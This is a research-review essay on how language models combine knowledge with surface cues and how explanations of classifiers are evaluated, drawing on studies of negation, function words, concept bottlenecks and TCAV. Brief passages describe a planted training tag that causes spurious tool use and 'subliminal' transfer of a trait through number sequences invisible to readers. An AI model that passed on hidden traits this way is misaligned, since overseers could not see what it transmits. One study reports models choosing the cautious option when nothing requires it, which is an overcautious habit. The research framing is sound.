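The researchers traced this to two competing processes. A transformer uses an operation called attention to carry information from one word's position to another. In Llama-3.1-8B, the early layers move information about "not" to the word it negates. The middle layers then build a representation of the negated phrase, so that "not gas" raises the score of "solid". They also lower the scores of words related to "gas", but less consistently. Attention in somewhat later layers works against this by raising the score of "frog", which is strongly associated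 with "amphibian".

To test this explanation, Zhou and colleagues restricted attention from a chosen layer onwards so that each position could draw only on itself and the first token. Accuracy on the negated sentences rose to between 64 and 69 percent, good evidence that the late layers cause some of the errors. The improvement is probably a little overstated, because they chose the best layer for each model using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so the shortcut is not the only cause.

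These models could process negation, but a stronger association often determined their answer. Missing knowledge therefore cannot explain these errors. The experiments only cover open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) completing a sentence without reasoning first, so stronger models may not make the same mistakes.

### Walking to the car wash

Several chat assistants, when asked whether someone should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, recommended walking, although the car has to be there. The question spread on social media in February 2026. *BrainBench* (2026) reports average accuracy of 40 percent on questions with unstated physical constraints of this kind. According to the paper, models have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it, because a short distance usually means that walking is sensible.

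Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how the two considerations combine. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and recorded the log-odds of "walk" against "drive" in seven open-weight models. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where no car is needed. If the models' answers depended on the need for the car, distance would not change their answers to the car-wash question.

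None of the curves was flat. In every model, the log-odds of walking fell with distance in much the same way for both trips, and the need for the car lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount:

   log-odds for the car wash ≈ log-odds for the coffee shop + δ

δ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1. Six of the seven models nevertheless recommended walking at short distances and switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the right answer because it only slightly favoured walking to begin with. Its log-odds of walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away were 0.9, or about 2.5 to 1. A shift of −2.5 brings them to −1.6, or about 5 to 1 in favour of driving.

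This is the most direct evidence that knowledge can add to a surface cue without replacing it. But the researchers measured the log-odds of an immediate answer, and a model that reasons before answering might combine knowledge and the cue differently.

For stronger models, which reveal only their text, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a small edit. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the constraint, because only the couch is too heavy to carry. They measured selectivity as

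   S = p(constraint applies) − p(constraint removed)

where each p is how often the model chose the option that the constraint requires. A model that always drives would score perfectly on the first kind of question but have a selectivity of zero. The table shows five of the ten models and the human raters.

| | Constraint applies | Constraint removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
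| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The strongest models hardly ever followed the tempting cue when the constraint applied. Instead, they erred by choosing the cautious option when nothing required it. Claude Opus 4.6 usually chose the cautious option in both versions of 19 scenarios and never consistently made the opposite mistake. This could itself be a surface habit of treating the less obvious answer as the safe one.

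People also made some of these errors, and the human figures are optimistic because Li and colleagues kept only scenarios on which most raters agreed, so the gap between people and the best models is small. Unlike the word "also", the cues in these tests make sense to people, since anyone can understand why a short distance is a reason to walk. The tests therefore concern a sensible rule applied where it doesn't fit, rather than a weak statistical pattern.

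Less sensible cues can also influence models' judgements. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad (2026) had six older models grade answers and stories with irrelevant labels attached, such as that the writer was an expert or that the text was new. Several kinds of label changed the grades, but the models' written reasons rarely mentioned the labels.

### Function words as places to store context

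The use of function words in a large language model may have little to do with evidence about the answer. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much of the preceding text they could recover from a model's internal representation of a single token. They trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the earlier words from that representation e and scored the result as

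   C = −ln P(earlier words | e)

A low score means the representation contains a lot of information about the context. Punctuation marks and determiners, such as "the", had the lowest scores in all the models examined, while nouns had some of the highest.

This may be because "the" has little meaning of its own. In a model that processes text from left to right, the representation at each position can draw on everything before it, and later positions can draw on that representation. The representation of a comma after a clause about taxes can therefore hold a summary of the clause. The reconstruction shows that the information is present, though a model might not use all of it.

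Feature attribution can give a token a high score when the evidence came from other words. Suppose two parties use commas equally often. A comma then provides no information about the speaker's party, so there is no basis for a logistic regression to give it a weight. But if a language model stores the main point of a clause at the comma that follows it, deleting the comma can change the model's prediction. LIME works by deleting words, so it could give the comma a high score even though the evidence came from the words before it.

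Razzhigaev and colleagues then removed function words and punctuation from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and from BABILong-4k, which requires the model to find facts scattered through a long text. The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy.

| Text | MMLU | BABILong-4k |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.430 | 0.388 |
| Without stop words | 0.365 | 0.331 |
| Without punctuation | 0.419 | 0.359 |
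| Without articles | 0.415 | 0.389 |
| Without words or marks that GPT-4o considered safe to remove | 0.403 | 0.360 |

These losses do not prove that the model needed the words to store context. Removing stop words can change the meaning of a question, since "from" and "to" determine who gave what to whom. Stripped text is also unlike most of what the model saw in training, which might be enough to lower accuracy. Having GPT-4o choose which words to remove addresses the change in meaning but only partly addresses the unfamiliarity, because the remaining text is still unusual.

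A better test would leave the text intact and stop later positions from attending to the function words, much as Zhou and colleagues disabled attention in their study. For comparison, the researchers could block the same number of content words. If blocking "the" and the commas did more harm than losing their meaning could explain, the model would probably be storing other information at those positions. Removing articles, which seem to matter least for meaning, lowered Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU by only 1.5 points and made no real difference on BABILong.

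### New cues from further training

A model with broad knowledge can still learn new surface cues during further training. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), researchers trained an agent, a language model that can use tools, to answer factual and mathematical questions. They added an arbitrary tag to some of the factual questions, for which searching the web was useful. When the tag later appeared on mathematical problems, the agent made many more unnecessary searches. In the reverse experiment, they added cues for writing code to mathematical training questions, but these cues had almost no effect when they appeared on factual questions. Whether a model learns a planted cue therefore depends on more than how often the cue appears.

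Subliminal learning is a stranger example. As Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, recount, Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one model can pass a trait to another through data with no visible relation to it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers.
2. Discard any output that contains something other than numbers and separators.
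3. Train a "student" model on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

In some cases, training on the teacher's digit sequences makes the student answer "cat" far more often, even though a person reading the sequences would find nothing about animals in them. The instruction slightly changes which digits the teacher produces, and training the student to reproduce those digits can also change its answers about animals. Other researchers found that the effect disappears if training skips the digits on which teacher and student would differ.

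Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends on narrow conditions. They used LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights W₀ fixed and learns a small correction:

   W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, so r, called the rank, limits how complex the correction can be. The size of the correction is set by α. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect was weak or absent at very low or very high ranks, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. They found no effect in Llama 3.1 at any rank they tried.

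For the effect to appear, the student also had to see a similar context in training and testing. At rank 32, the share of one Qwen model's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 percent when its standard opening instruction was present in both training and testing. When the instruction was left out of the test, the share was 12.9 percent. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI does not publish how it trains those models for customers, so it is unclear whether the same limits apply to them.

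Despite these limits, the experiment provides an example of a weak distributional signal that people cannot see. The number sequences are evidence about the teacher, as function words can be evidence about an author, but they contain no reason to prefer cats. The student's general knowledge did not stop it from acquiring the teacher's preference.

### How to tell addition from replacement

If knowledge replaces surface cues, changing a cue should make no difference once the meaning of a text settles the answer. If knowledge adds to the cues, the same change should shift the log-odds of the model's answer by the same amount whatever the text means. An intermediate possibility is that the shift shrinks as the meaning becomes clearer.

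Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these cases. Suppose that frequent use of "also" adds 0.5 to the log-odds that a speaker is a Moderate. In a speech with no political content, this raises the probability from 50 to 62 percent. If the speaker calls for lower taxes and the log-odds are already 3, it raises the probability from 95 to 97 percent. The model gives the cue the same weight in both speeches, but in the second it would almost never change the answer.

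An experiment on the Riksdag speeches could therefore use four versions of each text, combining two policy positions with two rates of function words, and compare the log-odds. The versions would be used only to test what a model responds to, and not for training like the edited film reviews, so it would not matter whether real Moderates use "also" more often.

A language model would first judge the four versions without examples, immediately and after reasoning. It would then train on labelled speeches and judge the versions again. If function words had no effect before training and a clear effect afterwards, the model's knowledge would have allowed it to judge without these cues but would not have prevented it from learning to use them. Having people judge the same versions would test the assumption that they ignore such words.

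If models rely on function words because they lack knowledge, then among models trained on the same speeches, those with more general knowledge should give these words less weight. Liusie and colleagues found only a mild stop-word bias in BERT compared with their randomly initialised model, which points in this direction. If the effect of the word "also" stayed the same from BERT to the largest language models, lack of knowledge would be a poor explanation for it.

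## Whether an explanation should follow the model or human concepts

Suppose a classifier relies on the word "also", and a political scientist asks why it assigned a speech to the Moderates. An explanation that lists "also" would be accurate but of little use to her. One that lists "lower taxes" would make sense to her and be wrong. Researchers often want explanations to be aligned with human concepts, but this phrase has at least three meanings:

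- Wording: the explanation uses terms that people understand.
- Computation: the model has an internal quantity that corresponds to a human concept, and its answer depends on that quantity.
- Reasons: the explanation points to the same things a person would point to.

Any one of these can be true without the other two. A developer could explain the prediction by the speech's formal tone. Everyone understands "formal", but few political scientists would accept it as a reason, and the model may not have measured formality at all. A model could also detect calls for lower taxes and base its answer on them, while the only explanation available is a list of numbered neurons. A heat map of an X-ray could highlight exactly where a doctor sees a bone spur without naming any concept, and the model may have responded only to the brightness of that spot.

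An explanation can be readable and accurately describe what a model does without matching human judgement. The pneumonia system had a readable rule that treated asthma as a sign of low risk, and it used that rule, but no doctor would have given asthma as a reason for low risk.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that researchers often confuse. A faithful explanation accurately represents how the model reached its prediction, while a plausible one convinces people. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on a reason the model never used. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst case.

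People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because they would have to know how the model works, and then they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject tests that compare explanations with the correct answers, since an explanation should be just as faithful when the model is wrong.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. A hypothetical system might highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the predictions that came with sensible-looking words and so make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

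*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes three ways to evaluate explanations. Application-grounded evaluation has experts do their real task, such as diagnosing patients. Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simpler task, such as predicting the model's output from the explanation. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal measure as a substitute for explanation quality, such as how few features a model has.

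Whether a test of an explanation needs human participants is a separate question from whether it measures how accurately the explanation reflects the model. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) comes close to equating the two, because it uses "human-grounded" for explanations that are useful to people and "functionally grounded" for those that accurately reflect the model. A two-word explanation does well on a functional measure of simplicity, which needs no participants, even if both words are wrong. Asking people to predict a model's output does need participants, but it partly tests whether the explanation matches the model.

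Researchers who want to test faithfulness without human judgement have to assume something about how models reason. Jacovi and Goldberg found three such assumptions in the literature:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

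All three assumptions can fail. In Pazzani's balloon experiment, a model that used only colour and one that used only the action would have classified every training photograph the same way. The third assumption fails for the phrase "not bad", where the effect of each word depends on the other.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, because every explanation approximates the model and leaves something out. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs, instead of rejecting it over a single counterexample.

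### Scoring the explanation of one sentence

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven datasets in which people had marked the words or sentences that support the correct answer. They proposed separate measures for agreement with people and for faithfulness. In their simplest form, the measures are

   overlap = words marked by both / words marked by either

   comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the marked words)

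   sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(marked words alone)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the class it originally predicted. Comprehensiveness is high if the model needed the marked words. Sufficiency is low if those words alone produce nearly the same prediction, so a lower score is better.

In an invented example, a logistic regression classifies the sentence "We also want lower taxes for those who work". Its constant is −1, and its weights towards the Moderates are 2.0 for "also", 1.5 for "those", 0.3 for "taxes", 0.2 for "lower" and zero for the rest. The score is

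   −1 + 2.0 + 1.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 3.0

so the probability of "Moderate" is 95.3 percent. Deleting "also" and "those" lowers it to 37.8 percent, while deleting "lower" and "taxes" lowers it only to 92.4 percent. A person has marked "lower taxes" as the evidence.

| Words in the explanation | Overlap | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "also", "those" | 0 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| "lower", "taxes" | 1 | 0.03 | 0.58 |

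The faithful explanation is "also" and "those", which don't overlap with the person's answer. If a researcher removes stop words from the explanation because they look uninformative, the two highest-scoring words left are "taxes" and "lower". The overlap rises from 0 to 1 and the explanation becomes far more plausible, but comprehensiveness falls from 0.58 to 0.03. A reader would wrongly think the classifier had learned the Moderates' tax policy.

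Removing stop words from the explanation changes only what the reader sees. The classifier can still use them unless they were also removed before training.

An analyst can filter the list honestly by noting what is missing. In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) proposes keeping a record of the evidence, assumptions and limitations behind an explanation as it passes from the analyst to the reader. In the example, the analyst could show only the political terms and report that the omitted words supplied 3.5 of the 4.0 points in favour of the Moderates.

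Comprehensiveness can be low even when an explanation is accurate, which matters for function words. Suppose the constant is zero and the same score of 3.0 comes from thirty words with a weight of 0.1 each. Deleting any two lowers the probability from 95.3 to 94.3 percent, so a perfectly accurate two-word explanation has a comprehensiveness of only 0.01. DeYoung and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging the results of deleting the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words. Explanations of a model that adds up hundreds of weak signals will still tend to have low comprehensiveness, because no short list of words is responsible for the model's answer.

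They used these averages to compare ways of ranking words, including LIME and attention weights, which show how strongly a network draws on its representation of each word. The table gives results for film reviews, commonsense questions and sentence pairs from SNLI. Agreement measures how highly each method ranks the words people marked.

| Data and method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
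|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Film reviews, LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Film reviews, random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| Commonsense, attention | 0.606 | 0.080 | 0.217 |
| Commonsense, LIME | 0.544 | 0.223 | 0.143 |
| Commonsense, random | 0.594 | 0.072 | 0.224 |
| SNLI, attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| SNLI, LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| SNLI, random | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

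On the commonsense questions, LIME matched people's choices slightly less well than a random ranking did, but deleting the words it picked changed the model's answers three times as much as deleting randomly ranked words. Attention matched people's choices better than LIME on five of the seven datasets, while LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six. The comprehensiveness measure favours LIME somewhat, because LIME also works by deleting words. On SNLI, LIME did best on all three measures, so an explanation can be both plausible and faithful when the model relies on words that people would choose.

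Agreement with people is also a poor indicator of a model's accuracy. DeYoung and colleagues trained a model that selects words from a film review and then classifies the review using only those words. When the model learned from human markings of the relevant words, its selections scored 0.124 for overlap with people's, and its classification scored 0.914. Without those markings, overlap fell to 0.012, but classification was just as good, at 0.920.

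### Testing a model for a human concept

A concept such as "calls for lower taxes" does not depend on any particular word, so a ranking of words may miss it. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) developed TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), a method for finding such concepts inside a trained network. It can test, for example, whether stripes matter for recognising zebras.

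1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run them all through the network and record the activations f(x), the numbers that one layer produces for each picture.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction v at right angles to its boundary represents "striped".
4. For each picture of a zebra, calculate how the network's zebra score h would respond to a small step in that direction:

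   S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive.

Even a random set of pictures produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures. They keep the concept only if the share differs reliably from one half.

The TCAV paper describes a test of the method on networks trained with pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers that had captions written on them. The captions were more reliable in some training sets than in others, so a network could learn to rely on the picture, the caption or both. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed what each network relied on, and the TCAV scores closely matched this. Fifty people looked at heat maps of the important pixels instead, and they correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52 percent of the time, when guessing would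 give 50 percent. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

TCAV can also show that a model weighs evidence differently from an expert. Kim and colleagues applied it to a network that grades diabetic eye disease. For the mildest grade of disease, the network gave weight to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next grade up, and it often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less importance. The explanation helped her because it used concepts she knew to show where the network differed from her own judgement.

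The score counts how often a concept raises the class score, but not by how much. A concept that raises the class score slightly for every picture gets 1, while one that raises it a lot for 40 percent of pictures and lowers it for the rest gets 0.4. The direction can also include more than its name suggests. When Kim and colleagues learned a direction from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes came first, perhaps because executives wear suits.

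Someone has to think of a concept before testing it, which is the most important limitation for unfamiliar features. A political scientist could test a party classifier for "calls for lower taxes" and "criticises the government", find that both matter, and never learn that the word "also" matters more.

### Building a model from human concepts

Instead of looking for human concepts in a finished model, developers can require the model to use them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks in two parts:

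   predicted concepts = g(input)

   answer = f(predicted concepts)

For a knee X-ray, g estimates concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and f uses those estimates to grade the arthritis. Experts have to label the concepts in the training data but not in later X-rays. Developers can train the two parts separately, train f on the outputs of a finished g, or train both together on

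   error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

where a larger λ gives the concepts more importance.

On the X-rays, with ten concepts, the jointly trained model had a slightly lower typical error than an ordinary network (0.418 compared with 0.441 on the severity scale). On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, it misidentified 19.9 percent of birds, compared with 17.5 percent for the ordinary network. With separate training, the concept model's error rate rose to 24.0 percent. Users can also correct the concept values the model predicts. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change that value and get a new grade. In simulations, such corrections substantially improved accuracy.

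The same idea now appears in systems based on language models. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system is also a concept bottleneck if a language model answers fixed questions about an input and a rule turns the answers into a decision. A political scientist could build one from questions such as "Does the speaker call for lower taxes?"

Skirzyński and colleagues also show how mistakes about concepts can accumulate. In one of their tests, a model checks a completed Sudoku using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. A board is valid only if all 27 are correct, so a single mistake makes the model reject a valid board. If each check independently fails 1 percent of the time, the model will reject

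   1 − 0.99²⁷ = 24 percent

of valid boards.

In a concept bottleneck, experts choose the concepts and the model computes its answer from them, so the answer can follow the experts' reasons. This provides alignment in all three senses only if the value for "bone spur" contains only information about bone spurs.

### What leaks through a bottleneck

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that the values can contain much more. They trained a bottleneck with two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. Both concepts were false for every image, so a second network that used the bottleneck's values to tell odd digits from even ones should have been right half the time, but it was right 69 percent of the time.

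The first network produces a probability instead of a plain yes or no, and this probability depends on what the digit looks like. It might give a 9 a 3 percent chance of being a 4 and a 0 a chance of 0.01 percent. Both mean "not a 4", but the second network can use the difference to tell the digits apart. Researchers call this leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as

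   leakage = model's accuracy − best accuracy possible from the true concepts

and sets it to zero if the result is negative. For the digits, leakage is 69 − 50 = 19 percentage points.

Training both parts together can make leakage worse. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' tests, the label was positive if at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the bottleneck contained only two of them. When the two known concepts agree, they settle the answer. When they disagree, which happens half the time, the missing concept decides. The best possible AUC from the two concepts is therefore

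   1 − ½ × ½ × ½ = 0.875

because half of the positive cases and half of the negative cases have one concept true and the other false, and a comparison between two such cases is a coin toss. The jointly trained model scored 0.999. It had hidden information about the third concept in the values for the other two.

A party classifier could leak in the same way. Suppose the bottleneck's probability of "yes" for the question "Does the speaker call for lower taxes?" is 95 percent when the speech contains "also" often and 90 percent when it does not. A reader would take both as "yes", but the rest of the model could use the difference to predict the speaker's party.

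Leakage can also make corrections harmful. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a common way to correct a concept is to replace its value with a low or high one (the 5th or 95th percentile of the values the model produces). This erases the small differences that carried other information, so the answer can get worse even though the concept is now right. Rounding each value to yes or no reduces leakage but does not always remove it. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could reveal a good deal about the data.

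Earlier research treated all leakage as a defect, but *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) says that leakage of information about the answer can be useful when the list of concepts is incomplete. It considers leakage of one concept into another always undesirable.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, goes further and argues that accurate models usually need some leakage, because experts can rarely list every concept that matters. In one experiment with only 22 of the bird concepts, a strict bottleneck identified 47.6 percent of birds correctly. A model that also had 500 unlabelled values identified 73.3 percent and recognised the concepts about as well.

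To keep that model responsive to corrections, Espinosa Zarlenga added a training penalty for wrong answers the model gave with all 22 concepts set to their true values. The penalty encourages the model to take those concepts from the values users can correct and to use its other values for information the concepts leave out. For an average species, 4.3 of the model's five largest weights belonged to the same concepts as in the strict bottleneck, compared with 2.0 without the penalty. Two strict bottlenecks trained from different random starting points agreed on 4.5.

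Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as evidence that the leaky model uses concepts much as the strict one does. But the gain of 26 percentage points presumably comes mainly from the 500 unlabelled values, many of which may have small weights. A list of the five largest weights would leave out their contribution, much as a list of political terms leaves out that of function words. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful and that experts' explanations are often partial. This is reasonable for a birdwatcher who wants help with identification, but not for someone who needs to know whether the model relies on the background of the photograph.

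### Naming what the model has learned

Methods that start from human concepts can find only what people already have a name for. Sparse autoencoders work in the opposite order and find features first. They are small networks that learn to rewrite a language model's activations a as a sum of a few directions d₁, d₂, …, chosen from a list that can contain many thousands. Training minimizes

   ‖ a − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …) ‖² + λ( f₁ + f₂ + … )

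where each f is zero or positive and shows how active a feature is. The second term keeps most features at zero. A person or another language model then reads the texts in which a feature is most active and writes a label for it.

A feature's label may fit worse than it seems. Suppose a feature is active in 10,000 passages, and the 20 in which it is most active are all about taxes. Someone who reads only those 20 would label it "taxes", even if just 3,000 of the 10,000 mention taxes. A feature can also be inactive where its label applies. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes features that appear to detect words beginning with a certain letter but miss some of those words because a more specific feature activates instead. A fair check of a label therefore needs passages where the feature is only weakly active, and passages that fit the label but were chosen without regard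 to the feature.

Some of these problems may arise because no existing word fits. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people should invent new words for machine concepts, and for human concepts they want to teach machines. A good new word would be general enough to reuse in many situations and specific enough to convey precise information.

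In one study, researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the embeddings of those words. One word let users control the length of the model's answers, and another made repeated answers more varied. This shows that a model can learn a new word for something people want from it. But people already understand length and variety, so these examples don't show that a person can learn a concept that only the model had.

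Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni note that people can learn from the explanations of a model that outperforms them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (PNAS, 2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried this in chess with AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human player by playing against itself.

They compared AlphaZero's activations for lines of play it preferred, z⁺, with those for worse alternatives, z⁻. For each concept they looked for the simplest direction v that satisfied

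   v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

for all pairs. They then applied two filters. A concept had to be teachable, meaning that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions and then choose better moves in new ones. It also had to be new, which they judged by whether activations from AlphaZero's own games captured it better than activations from human games.

Four top grandmasters solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set. They had learned from positions and moves, without a name or definition for any concept. With only four players and no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from learning the concepts rather than from practice. It is still the best evidence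 here that people can learn to use features they previously lacked.

The same approach would probably not work for a word such as "also". A grandmaster can study an idea in a single position, but a small difference in word frequency shows up only across many speeches.

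## What people do with explanations that name unintuitive features

If an explanation of a classifier that predicts political party lists the word "also", the reader still has to work out why the word matters and may get the reason wrong. Researchers have mostly studied this problem with content words whose meaning suggests one class but that the classifier counts as evidence for the other.

### "Problems" in praise and "fit" in complaints

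In *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) trained a logistic regression classifier for each of five Amazon product categories, including automotive products and pet supplies, to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. They trained each classifier on 200,000 reviews, half with one star and half with five, using the TF-IDF scores of single words as features. Every classifier reached an F1 score of at least 0.90 on 10,000 other reviews from its category.

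Some of the most predictive words seem to indicate the wrong sentiment. "Problems" predicted praise, because satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". "Fit" predicted a complaint, because buyers expect a car part to fit and mention it mainly when it doesn't. "Minutes" predicted praise for automotive products, which people could install in minutes, and complaints about pet products, which broke within minutes.

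A strange weight can also come from overfitting, where the classifier learns chance patterns in its training data. Qu and colleagues left such cases aside and studied words that also predict the sentiment of new reviews.

The researchers used a language model called BART to find unintuitive words without asking people about each one. BART can estimate how likely one text is to follow from another. In each product category, the researchers took the 200 words with the highest weights and the 200 with the lowest, and had BART estimate the probability that each word is "positive" in reviews of those products. BART had no labelled reviews to learn from, so its estimates reflected what the words generally suggest. The researchers counted a word as unintuitive if the classifier treated it as evidence of praise but BART gave it less than a 20 percent probability of being positive. They also counted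 signs of complaint that BART rated above 80 percent, and words in between, which suggest neither sentiment clearly.

To check these estimates, 300 people judged 600 words, with five people per word. Each word's score was

   ( number answering "positive" + ½ × number answering "not sure" ) / 5

so a word with three votes for "positive", one for "not sure" and one for "negative" scored 0.7. The scores had a correlation of 0.91 with BART's probabilities. The researchers had deliberately picked words from the whole range of probabilities, which tends to raise a correlation, but BART clearly predicted people's first impressions well.

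In the main experiment, the same 300 people each saw four unintuitive words. They decided whether each word was a sign of praise or complaint, listed ways reviewers might use it, and said whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. One group of 50 had no help, and five other groups had one or two of these tools:

- Distribution: a pie chart of how many training reviews containing the word were positive and how many were negative.
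- Examples: 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word.
- Patterns: up to five typical phrases for each sentiment, such as "5 minutes to install" and "broke within minutes", with sample reviews.

To find the patterns, a program started from the word and added its neighbours, up to five on each side, until BART gave the phrase a probability above 80 percent of expressing the review's sentiment. The program selected the most frequent phrase first, then other frequent phrases that differed in meaning from those it had already selected.

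Without tools, people chose the right sentiment 50 percent of the time. In 25 percent of cases, they chose the right sentiment and also accepted the word as strong evidence. Guessing would give the same results. The table shows where each set of tools led to a statistically significant improvement.

| Tools | Right sentiment | Right sentiment and accepted as evidence | Valid uses listed |
|---|---|---|---|
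| Examples | no | yes | yes |
| Patterns | yes | no (p = 0.056) | yes |
| Distribution | yes | yes | no |
| Examples and distribution | yes | yes | no |
| Patterns and distribution | yes | yes | yes |

People who saw only the pie chart judged the words quickly and more accurately than people without tools, but they did not rate the system as more understandable, helpful or trustworthy. Combining the chart with examples or patterns improved all three ratings without increasing the reported workload. None of the tools made people more confident in their answers.

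The chart's success is less impressive than it seems, because anyone who picks the larger slice will usually agree with the classifier. The question about evidence has a more serious weakness, because Qu and colleagues used only words whose removal made a classifier significantly less accurate. The right answer was always that the system should use the word, so a tool that persuaded people to accept every feature would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn to accept a useful feature, but not that they can tell it from an artefact. The researchers warn that numbers alone may lead people to accept a feature without understanding it.

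The participants' written answers are better evidence of understanding. Most of the 3,447 uses they listed were concrete examples, but 56 were about why people mention something. One participant wrote that customers are rarely happy just because a product works, the same reasoning that explains "fit".

The study did not test function words, because the researchers removed stop words before training. Their tools would probably be less useful for such words. In the logistic regression example, the invented function word appears in about 86 percent of one party's speeches and 80 percent of the other's, so a pie chart would show a split of 52 percent to 48. For the invented policy term, the split would be 91 percent to 9. The pattern tool needs a short phrase that expresses the class on its own, and there may be no such phrase for "also".

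### How people read highlighted words

Readers can also misjudge how important a word was to the model, even when the explanation shows it. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 sentences from reviews, in which darker red shading marked words as more important to the model. The workers rated the importance of one word in each sentence to the model from 1 to 7. The researchers had assigned the shades at random, so a word's length and meaning did not affect the right answer.

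Shading had by far the largest effect on the 7,500 ratings. Ratings also rose with a word's length up to about eight letters and were lower in longer sentences. Words that expressed strong approval or disapproval got higher ratings too, which suggests that people partly rated what they would have used themselves. One worker gave a full stop only 3 out of 7, despite its red shading, because its importance made no sense to them.

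The effect of word length appeared again in a study of German speakers and in another whose shading came from integrated gradients, the attribution method Du and colleagues used. Most function words are short and express no sentiment, so readers may underrate their importance even when the highlighting is correct. Showing importance as bars above the words removed the effect of length, but most of the other distortions remained.

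Schuff and colleagues asked people for ratings, and only a few voluntary comments mentioned reasons. Qu and colleagues overstate what the study measured when they say it found that people made up wrong reasons for the random highlights.

### Conclusions an explanation does not support

Interviews about credit decisions give better evidence that people fill gaps with their own assumptions. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) showed nine people how a model had scored an application for a higher credit card limit. One of the explanations was a set of curves, each showing how the applicant's score would change if one feature, such as the number of loans, changed and the others stayed the same.

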